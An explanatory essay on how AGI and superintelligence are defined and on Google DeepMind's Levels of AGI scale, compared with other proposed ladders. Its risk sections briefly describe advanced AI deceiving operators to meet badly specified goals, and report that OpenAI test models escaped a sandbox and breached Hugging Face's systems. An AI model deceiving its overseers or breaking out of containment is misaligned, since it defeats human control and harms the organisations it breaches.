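# Artificial superintelligence as an endpoint, and AGI progress as a series of levels

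## What do AGI, superintelligence and levels of AI mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general AI system that exceeds human ability. AI companies name one or the other as their goal, forecasters predict when each will arrive, and many people fear ASI. People mostly talk about both as events that will happen on a particular day, or already have.

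Eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead sorted AI systems into levels and advised the field to follow progress from one level to the next in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The looseness of the older vocabulary helps explain what they were arguing against.

### Narrow AI and general AI

A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks. Stockfish, for example, can only play chess. A general system can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody built it for. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can draft a letter, fix code and explain a tax form.

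The human mind is the model for generality. People can cook, argue, do mathematics and enjoy a film, to use examples from *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning. But people's abilities are also uneven, and someone strong at chess may be hopeless at tennis. Generality is a matter of degree, and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

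Breadth is also different from skill. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. (Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text.) Morris and colleagues rate breadth and skill separately, calling them "generality" and "performance".

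Many writers instead treat narrow AI, AGI and ASI as three successive levels, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does. This is adequate as a first orientation, but a narrow system can also be superhuman at its task. Calculators, for example, have been better than any person at arithmetic for half a century.

### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that countries able to automate their factories and armies completely would enter an arms race too fast for diplomacy. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could pick up general knowledge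 and reason with it, and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any part of industrial or military operations. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound much more benign.

Gubrud, the first person known to have used the term "artificial general intelligence", judged such a system by whether it could replace people at jobs like running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He also doubted that machines would stop for long at the human level. Even a machine that only matched human intelligence would work without tiring, and its owners could copy it without waiting twenty years for each copy to grow up and go to school. Gubrud thought it likely that AI would develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

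Gubrud's usage did not spread. The current term comes from a separate coinage a few years later. Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the levels paper with seven others. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. They date the coinage to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers 2002 and 2005.

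The main alternative at the time was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it partly because philosophers already used it for the idea that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) used its title, then a new term, to name research aimed at engineering general intelligence in the short term. The term later came to refer also to the moment when such intelligence is achieved.

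### Which humans, and which tasks?

Legg described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this description doesn't specify which people or which tasks.

Definitions of advanced AI differ widely in which people they compare a system with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes several definitions. "High-level machine intelligence", a term common in surveys of experts, must carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Top human-expert dominating AI" must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a standard somewhere between these two, based on abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and explicitly excludes their pooled knowledge.

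The choice of tasks matters just as much. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues like that economic value can be measured, but they object that emotional intelligence and artistic creativity may have no clear price. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests of AGI, one of which is cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen. A machine without a robot body would fail that test, though it might easily meet Legg's definition.

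*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because humans differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. It also argues that humans are not general in any formal sense, since they routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for any computer. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

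This objection seems right about the bare phrase, but it is much weaker against a definition that specifies which people and which tasks it covers. "Taller than average" has no definite meaning until someone says which group the average is for. So it is worth asking what the reference group is in any claim about AGI, meaning the people to whom the machine is compared.

### Superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines an ASI as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. The report excludes systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as AlphaFold.

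AlphaFold is a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this better than the world's top scientists, according to Morris and colleagues, but it cannot summarise a newspaper article.

Chess makes the same point with numbers. Players have Elo ratings, which, as Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) explains, come from the results of games, with a higher rating meaning a better chance of winning. TechSpot, a technology news site, puts Stockfish at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the highest rating that Magnus Carlsen ever reached, and many people consider Carlsen the best human player in history. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is *d* points stronger can expect a share of the points equal to

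1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a gap of 800 points this is 1/1.01, or about 99%, so Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about one point in a hundred games. The figure is rough because chess programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs. The gap keeps growing, and Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18. Further gains in rating, however large, would not bring Stockfish closer to being an ASI, because they would all be in chess.

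Researchers disagree about how far an ASI must surpass humans, and which humans it must surpass. Morris and colleagues compare it with every individual person, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with large, well-organised groups of experts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people have begun to say "AGI" when they mean ASI.

### An endpoint or a series of levels

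Because definitions of AGI differ so much, anyone who treats it as a single event will have trouble saying whether it has happened. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI. He thought the new model "might" be the one that marked its arrival, and left users to decide. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another account of the same briefing, in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that the word has become a marketing term. Musser more usefully concludes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. More facts about the model would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides define AGI differently.

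Dividing progress into levels can avoid a dispute over definitions, as it does for self-driving cars. The date when the self-driving car arrives depends on whether a robotaxi that serves only part of one city counts. Engineers avoid this question by using six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a human does all the driving, and at Level 5 the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. The levels in between include cars that steer while the driver watches the road, and cars that need no driver but only within certain areas. A lawmaker can write one rule for cars that need a watchful driver and another for cars that don't, without deciding whether "the self-driving car" is here.

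Morris and colleagues took the driving scale as their model. The last of their six principles, "Focus on the Path to AGI, not a Single Endpoint" (the path principle, for short), is to define and track stages on the way to AGI instead of one finishing point. They intend each level to have its own tests, list of risks, and consequences for how people should work with the system. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published the paper in 2024 as *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

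The six principles come from a review of nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas. The other five are to judge a system by its capabilities, not the processes behind them; to consider both generality and performance; to require cognitive and metacognitive tasks (such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help) but not physical ones; to count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it; and to test it on tasks that people value in real life (ecological validity).

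If AGI is defined only by capabilities, a system need not be conscious or think like a human to qualify. If the definition requires only the potential to perform tasks, a system can qualify even if the company that built it withholds it for legal or safety reasons. That system would not qualify under a definition that required machines to have replaced a certain share of workers.

### Percentiles and benchmarks

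Morris and colleagues use percentiles to define the middle levels of their scale. A person's percentile is the percentage of a group that they outperform, so a runner at the 90th percentile of a club is faster than 90% of its members. The lowest of the middle levels starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

The word "skilled" changes the result a lot. Suppose 20 out of 100 adults can program, and a system programs better than 10 of those 20. It is at the 50th percentile of the skilled adults but the 90th percentile of all 100, because it also beats the 80 who cannot program. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, instead propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the particular skill. The same system can therefore correctly be placed at quite different percentiles under the two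 papers' definitions.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. People use it to compare AI systems, and if enough humans take the same test under the same conditions, a system's score can also be ranked as a percentile among theirs. A high score can be misleading if the questions and answers were in a model's training data, because the model may just be reproducing memorized answers. This is why Burnell and colleagues want unpublished test questions.

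In 2023, Morris and colleagues defined the levels of their scale but did not provide a benchmark for measuring systems against it. They described what a benchmark should contain, and argued that people would have to keep adding new tasks to it, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. They called their own placement of existing systems approximate.

### A path with a defined top

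The scale has five levels of performance above "No AI". A general system at the highest level is an ASI, which outperforms 100% of humans over a wide range of tasks. That level gives the scale an endpoint, although Morris and colleagues built the scale to turn attention away from one.

Ending the scale at ASI can reasonably be defended. The path principle warns against treating AGI as the endpoint, and ASI lies beyond AGI. Any scale with numbered levels also has a last one. The scale for driving automation ends at Level 5, and people don't ignore Levels 2 to 4 because of that.

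Still, Morris and colleagues describe the top level, ASI, much as people describe an endpoint. They expect many of the worst dangers, including threats to human existence, to emerge at the top two levels, and they discuss the military advantage that the first nation to achieve ASI might gain. Two of the eight authors, Legg and Allan Dafoe, later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which treats ASI as the destination. In that report, Genewein and colleagues don't divide AGI or ASI into finer levels, saying their purpose does not need them. Yet they also suggest that the future may hold a series of transformative changes instead of a single great step. The same researchers seem to find it hard to describe AI progress without using both ideas, an endpoint and a series of steps.

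## How does the five-level scale work?

The Levels of AGI scale is a table whose rows show how well a system performs and whose two columns show whether it is narrow or general. Morris and colleagues chose the table's examples in 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
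| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Jigsaw's toxicity detectors, Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, PaLI, Watson; the best language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
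| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI): not yet achieved |

### The rows

Level 0 is for systems that don't count as AI, however well they perform. It includes calculator software, which is better than any person at arithmetic, and compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. The example of a general-purpose system at this level is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. It can handle almost any task because humans do the work. Level 0 is therefore a category outside the scale, and the levels of performance run from 1 to 5.

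Level 1, Emerging, compares a system with an unskilled person. One example is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved toy blocks around a simulated world in response to typed English. The next level, Competent, begins at the median of people who have learned the task, so Emerging covers the range from someone who has never tried it to someone just below that median. A program that plays chess like a beginner is Emerging, and so is one that beats 45% of the people who can play.

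The Competent row includes voice assistants, programs that flag abusive comments, a Google model that answers questions about pictures (PaLI) and IBM's Watson. Watson looks underrated here, since it beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Morris and colleagues used their judgement to place these systems in rows and did not measure their percentiles.

They give the fullest explanation for DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. They rate it Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. It misses Exceptional because it sometimes draws hands with the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible text. In ordinary use, they think, it may only be Competent, because most users can't write the prompts that bring out its best work. (Skilled users had begun selling theirs.)

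This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't follow their own rule. From Competent upward, the percentiles should compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. Most people have never learned to draw well, so a system could beat most people and still be worse than the median illustrator.

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and papers from 2024 and 2025 still use that name. Its two examples are Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that won a match against Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Both are one row below AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. The top row requires a system to outperform everyone, and winning a match against one champion is evidently not enough to qualify.

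### Where chatbots stood in 2023

A general system's overall level is the standard it meets on most tasks. A Competent AGI must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, though it may be Expert or Superhuman at some of them.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 were Competent at short essays and simple coding. The systems were Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. Morris and colleagues recommended that developers include the mixture of levels in each model's documentation, because a single label doesn't show how much a system's level varies between tasks.

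This placement applies only to models from 2023. The label "Emerging AGI" is also easy to misread. Someone could truthfully say that Google DeepMind researchers had classed ChatGPT as a kind of AGI by 2023, but the same researchers wrote that the next level, Competent AGI, best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached it.

### Where older definitions land

The scale is attractive partly because rival definitions of AGI can be placed on it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues place this definition at the Emerging level. They agree that breadth is crucial, but don't think it is enough if a model's code or mathematics is not reliably correct.

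Three definitions land at Competent:

- Shane Legg's, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.
- Murray Shanahan's, an AI that is not specialized but can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human.
- Mustafa Suleyman's "artificial capable intelligence", a system that can carry out complex tasks with many steps in the open world.

OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, lands at Exceptional.

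So two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have the same opinion of the system they are discussing, because one uses "AGI" to mean row 1 and the other uses it to mean row 4.

The matches are rough, though. Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Far fewer than half of skilled investors could do that, so his test, taken literally, belongs well above the 50th percentile.

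OpenAI's definition is also hard to place. Morris and colleagues don't explain why a system would need 99th-percentile skill to replace workers. An employer might well replace a worker with a system of only median skill if it cost less. In their discussion of risks, they expect job losses at Expert AGI, as machines become able to substitute for people in more and more industries. Perhaps substitution begins at Expert and covers most work only at Exceptional. That would reconcile the two passages, but Morris and colleagues don't say so.

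### What the scale leaves open

The scale uses exact percentiles, but it doesn't specify which tasks a system must perform to qualify for the general column. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the ability to learn new skills. They did not list tasks, partly because they thought people from many organizations and disciplines should have a say. Burnell and colleagues took up the work of defining the benchmark in 2026 with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities.

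The choice of tasks affects whether an ordinary person would rate as Competent. If the list holds only things that nearly everyone learns to do, such as reading a letter or following directions, then nearly everyone belongs to the skilled group, and the median adult would be near the middle of it, or roughly Competent. If the list is mostly things like programming, contract law and organic chemistry, an ordinary adult would be Emerging, because almost nobody has most of those skills. With that list, a Competent AGI would have a broader range of skills than any single person, without being outstanding at any of them.

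A system might also have to pass certain tasks. It could pass 95% of a benchmark and still be unable to learn anything new. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, which suggests such a system should fail, but they leave the question open.

Their paper contains three different answers to the question of what share of tasks a system must pass. They define the levels by performance on "most" tasks, and later write of passing "the majority" of a benchmark. They also call the right share an open research question and name no figure, but expect it to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. Finally, they write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level, which, read strictly, means that it needs a perfect score.

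Another open question is whether the humans in the comparison may use tools. Morris and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task. For example, they suggest that the best way to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough may be to compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, because many drivers already have it.

The question matters more as tools improve. A translator with a good AI system is much harder to outperform than one with a dictionary. If people may use the system being tested, they should rarely do worse than it, because they can submit its answers.

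In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) scored several families of AGI definitions on how well the public could use them to settle a claim that AGI has arrived. She or he gave the Levels scale high marks for its treatment of generality and for being explicit about autonomy, but only partial marks for its tests, human reference group and revision procedure. Aguilera Briones also notes that the choice of benchmarks and any future revision remain tied to Google DeepMind, whose own systems are on the scale.

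These are one person's scores, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other people still need to apply the method independently. The partial mark for the reference group seems right, but the reason for it seems wrong. Aguilera Briones says the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, but that link is the only thing the table defines exactly. The table leaves out who counts as skilled, how many skilled people to test and which tools they may use.

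### Ten tasks, three levels

A small example shows how much depends on the required share of tasks. Suppose a system takes tests on ten tasks and scores at these percentiles of skilled adults:

99.9, 99, 97, 95, 92, 91, 90, 60, 55, 30

The scores are in descending order. If a system has to reach a level on *k* of the tasks, its overall level is the level of its *k*-th best score.

| Rule | Tasks needed | Deciding score | Overall level |
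|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 of 10 | 91 | Expert |
| Nine in ten | 9 of 10 | 55 | Competent |
| All | 10 of 10 | 30 | Emerging |

The three rules can place the same system, with the same scores, at three different levels. Each rule has some support in Morris and colleagues' paper, so two careful readers could disagree by two levels.

Changing the task list can change the result just as easily. If the testers drop the three weakest tasks, the system is Expert under every rule. If they instead split the weakest task into five, and the system scores at the 30th percentile on each, it reaches the 90th percentile on seven of the 14 tasks. That is exactly half, so the system is no longer Expert even under the most lenient rule.

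Letting the human group use tools has a similar effect. Suppose people are allowed to use software on the two tasks where the system scored 91 and 90, and this pushes the system just below the 90th percentile on both. It then reaches Expert level on only five of the original ten tasks, which doesn't satisfy the "more than half" rule, so it is rated Competent.

The strictest rule has at least one real user. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes a scale of autonomous AI from AAI-0 to AAI-4 and sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. To reach level *ℓ*, a system must satisfy

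*F*<sub>*f*</sub> ≥ *θ*<sub>*f*,*ℓ*</sub> for every family *f*,

where *F*<sub>*f*</sub> is the system's worst score on any set of tests in the family and *θ*<sub>*f*,*ℓ*</sub> is the threshold for that family and level. A system therefore can't make up for a poor memory with brilliant reasoning.

A rule based on the worst score makes sense for someone who plans to leave a system alone with open-ended work, where it will eventually face a task it does badly. But under that rule, a single badly designed test could largely determine the rating, and most people would fail. Morris and colleagues don't expect a perfect score for a similar reason. They point out that individual humans also perform inconsistently across tasks but are still generally intelligent.

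The rule of about nine in ten seems the closest of the three to what Morris and colleagues intend. If so, the word "most" is misleading, and most of the system's excellent scores in this example don't affect its level.

### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the table's columns. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind himself, and they call the Levels scale a valuable starting point. But generality, they argue, comes in degrees and is not a binary property, and anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how general it is. They replace the two columns with five steps, above a G.0 for systems that can't do any task:

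- **G.1, single speciality:** the system masters one task, such as a single game. AlphaGo is here.
- **G.2, task domain mastery:** it masters a set of closely related tasks. Waymo's self-driving cars are here.
- **G.3, multiple task domain mastery:** it works across domains that take different cognitive abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, are here.
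- **G.4, majority task domain mastery:** it works across most domains of human cognitive tasks.
- **G.5, fully general:** it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

The criticism is fair. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. That range can grow one task at a time, but their table has only two categories, narrow and general. It puts a Go program and a self-driving car in the same category, although driving involves many more kinds of task than Go. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a column for an "intermediate state" between narrow and general.

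The five-level scale also has problems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3, even though they rate Claude higher on every other dimension they use. G.4 has the same difficulty with shares discussed earlier, because a majority of domains can't be determined until someone decides what counts as a domain.

Their steps also require a system to "operate successfully" but don't set a percentile for how well it must perform. The other dimensions in their scheme are autonomy, the complexity of a system's goals and its power to affect its surroundings, none of which measures skill compared with humans. So they have refined the generality axis of the Levels table but dropped the performance axis.

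Counting the tasks on which a system reaches each level preserves both. The system in the ten-task example is at least Emerging on ten tasks, Competent on nine, Expert on seven, Exceptional on two and Superhuman on none. These five numbers show its breadth at every depth without requiring anyone to choose a required share of tasks first, but they still depend on which tasks are on the list.

### Ladders that measure something else

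Other researchers and companies have built ladders whose steps don't measure performance against people, or do so only in part. The best known is OpenAI's. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its employees five stages of progress, and TechCentral, a technology news site, reprinted the report:

1. **Chatbots** can hold a conversation.
2. **Reasoners** can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools.
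3. **Agents** can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf.
4. **Innovators** can come up with new innovations.
5. **Organisations** can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's executives thought the company was then at the first stage and close to the second. They called the list a work in progress.

The levels are kinds of work, ordered roughly by how much responsibility a person would have to hand over. Only the second level's description includes a human to compare with. That description is fairly precise and even specifies whether the person may use tools, which Morris and colleagues left open.

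Since the stages are different activities, a system need not reach them in order. A program might find a new drug without being able to run errands for three days. AlphaFold was never a chatbot, but it has already given biologists new predictions of protein structures.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on this list. AGI is OpenAI's stated goal, but none of the five stages has that name. By the charter's definition, AGI might come around the third or fourth stage. The fifth seems to lie beyond it, because no individual can do the work of a large organisation. Axios, in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), was more sceptical of the scale and suggested that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

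Axios also wrote that neither OpenAI's five levels nor Google's mention the possibility of AI acting without human direction. This is hard to square with OpenAI's third stage. It is true of the five performance levels, but Morris and colleagues have a second scale, in the same paper, for exactly this purpose. It describes how people and AI share the work:

- **No AI:** a human does everything.
- **Tool:** a human fully controls the task and automates small parts of it, for instance with a grammar checker.
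- **Consultant:** the AI takes a substantial role, but only when someone calls on it, for instance to summarize documents.
- **Collaborator:** the human and the AI work as equals.
- **Expert:** the AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does parts of the task.
- **Agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

Morris and colleagues keep the two scales separate because greater ability allows more autonomy but doesn't require it. For example, a driving instructor may want a car with no automation even after cars can drive themselves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings support the separation, since they give Waymo's cars more autonomy but less generality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

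In 2023, Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely only at Exceptional AGI or ASI. OpenAI put agents at the third of its five levels, before innovators. These agents would act for a user for several days, which falls short of full autonomy, but OpenAI evidently expected useful agents to arrive fairly early.

In *How Far Are We From AGI*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024) also start from the six principles behind the Levels scale, but their three levels rank systems by how little they depend on people. Embryonic AGI, where they place the AI of the time, including GPT-4, matches or beats humans on particular benchmarks. Superhuman AGI can fully replace humans in real-world tasks. Ultimate AGI, which they think may be unattainable, can improve itself without human help, given only a goal, even a vague one.

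The paper illustrates the steps with a coding assistant. At the first level, it offers code that a person has to check. At the second, it also writes the tests and supervises the program's release. At the third, one assistant coordinates several second-level assistants and needs only very general instructions.

Feng and colleagues set a much lower threshold for "superhuman" than the Levels scale does. They would class a system that could take over human jobs as Superhuman AGI, whereas Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's similar definition one level below Superhuman. Anyone comparing forecasts of "superhuman AI" therefore needs to check which scale each forecaster means.

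Feng and colleagues' criteria for their three levels are also unsettled. They write that second-level systems might show creativity and make complex decisions, but in their table of characteristics both abilities first appear at the third level. The third level also requires empathy and strong alignment with human values, so the kind of system many people worry about most, one that could improve itself without help but did not share human values, would not clearly fit any level. The Levels scale avoids this problem by rating only what a system can do.

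Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational goals into levels by the kind of thinking they involve, from recalling facts through comprehension, application, analysis and synthesis to evaluation. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recommends it as far more suitable for testing AI than the Levels table. One advantage is that an examiner can write questions for each level. But the order comes from human education, and machines need not follow it. In the 2023 placement, language models were Competent at writing short essays, which takes some synthesis, but only Emerging at tasks that depend on getting facts right.

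The newest proposed series of steps begins near the top of the Levels scale. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Those steps would divide the range that Morris and colleagues cover with a single cell, ASI.

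## Why follow the path instead of an endpoint?

Morris and colleagues defend the path principle in a single paragraph, mostly by analogy with self-driving cars. The rest of their paper contains better reasons, and a sympathetic reader can add others, but each rests on a premise that a sceptic might reject.

### One scale for rival definitions

Levels let people who define AGI differently discuss the same system. They can reveal a disagreement as well as dissolve one. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI as defined in the company's charter. Someone who prefers Murray Shanahan's less demanding definition might well have agreed that AGI was here.

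But Morris and colleagues place the charter's definition at Exceptional AGI and Shanahan's two levels lower, at Competent. On their scale, OpenAI's statement implies that Astra matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, while the person agreeing with it may believe only that Astra matches the 50th percentile.

This argument assumes that rival definitions measure the same thing and differ only in how much of it they require, but some measure different things. Morris and colleagues review nine definitions and place five of them on their scale. They leave out the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, because people are easy to fool and language models already pass some versions. They also leave out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a computer that really has a mind, because scientists have no agreed way to test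 for consciousness. Those are good reasons for leaving both off a practical scale, but they won't persuade anyone who thinks that a machine without understanding isn't intelligent.

Even the charter's definition fits the scale imperfectly. It requires a system to be "highly autonomous", but Morris and colleagues measure autonomy separately, so placing the definition at Exceptional captures only the part about skill. A shared scale would still help, because companies and forecasters mostly argue about skill when they argue about AGI.

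### Risks that arrive before AGI

A government that waited for AGI before acting would be too late to prevent many earlier harms. Morris and colleagues think policymakers should consider nearer risks as well as extreme scenarios, and they outline which risks could arise at each level.

"Levels of AGI" predicts that for all narrow systems, and for general systems below Expert AGI, most of the danger will come from what people do with AI. A fraudster might use it to deceive people, and a careless user might cause harm by accident. Emerging and Competent systems also get tasks wrong. At Expert AGI, mistakes become less of a problem, but job losses grow. The gravest threats come at Exceptional AGI and ASI, where a system that outperforms its operators at many tasks might, for example, deceive them to achieve a goal they had specified badly.

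Some risks shrink as systems improve, and describing only an endpoint would miss this. It's less clear that the risk from mistakes does. An Expert system would make fewer mistakes, but people would also check its work less often, and the ones they missed could be serious.

Morris and colleagues also describe a risk that isn't tied to any particular level. If AI moves up the scale faster than regulators and diplomats can respond, it could destabilize international relations. This risk comes from how little time passes between levels, so anyone watching for one event would miss it.

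The weak premise is that a system's overall level is a good guide to its dangers. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that a system that became strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning might be dangerous. Such a system could still be poor at most other things, and its overall rating would then be Emerging.

Events in 2026 strengthen the doubt. Fried reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. For that rating, OpenAI needed to assess the model's hacking ability but not its general level. In July, the company had disclosed that models it was testing escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

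A breach of that kind is hard to describe as a risk from human misuse. The models may already have been at Expert AGI or above, in which case the 2023 pairing of risks with levels still holds. Or systems may be able to break out of their limits at a lower level than Morris and colleagues expected. Nobody can tell which is true without a benchmark for the levels.

Morris and colleagues saw part of this problem. They suggested that an AGI benchmark could test for the specific dangerous abilities in Anthropic's safety policy, connecting their levels to particular precautions. They also leaned towards testing for skills such as deception and advanced biochemistry, while admitting that a public test might help malicious people train systems in those skills. They called for a more complete analysis of the risks at each level. Their pairing is best read as a set of rough predictions, which supports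 the modest claim that many harms come before AGI. Safety rules that need a precise trigger have to be based on particular abilities.

### Ability and autonomy

The risks also depend on how much people let a system do alone, so Morris and colleagues pair their six levels of autonomy with levels of ability. They predict which level of ability will "unlock" each role for the AI.

| Role of the AI | Possible with | Likely with | Examples of new risks |
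|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Emerging narrow AI | Competent narrow AI | People lose skills; established industries suffer disruption |
| Consultant | Competent narrow AI | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| Collaborator | Emerging AGI | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment to AI; rapid social change |
| Expert | Exceptional narrow AI | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui, a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
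| Agent | No prediction | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its designers or users didn't intend.

In the table, a general system can fill a role with less skill than a narrow system needs. An Emerging AGI can be a useful consultant, for example, while a narrow system probably has to be Expert. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the uneven skills of general systems. A system that is Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at a few tasks, and people can consult it about those.

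People can also give a very capable system a modest role. A hospital could use an Exceptional AGI only to summarize a patient's records when a doctor asks. The most immediate risk would then be that doctors trust the summaries too much, as it would be with a far weaker model. If the hospital let the system prescribe drugs by itself, misalignment would matter much more, even though the system would be no more capable. A regulator whose only category was "AGI" would have to treat the two cases alike, but one with separate scales for capability and autonomy could allow a highly capable system while limiting its autonomy.

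People may hand over control before a system is good enough, although the word "unlocks" suggests that they will wait. A company can let a mediocre system act alone because that is cheaper than paying someone to supervise it. Morris and colleagues say their agent level implies a system that can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and consult a human when needed. Yet the first risk they list for agents is misalignment. These claims are consistent only if people sometimes give full autonomy to systems that don't meet that description.

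Another problem with the last row is that the table mentions only general systems as agents. Morris and colleagues say elsewhere that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably be a narrow system, at the Exceptional or Superhuman level, yet such a car would be about as autonomous as a machine can be.

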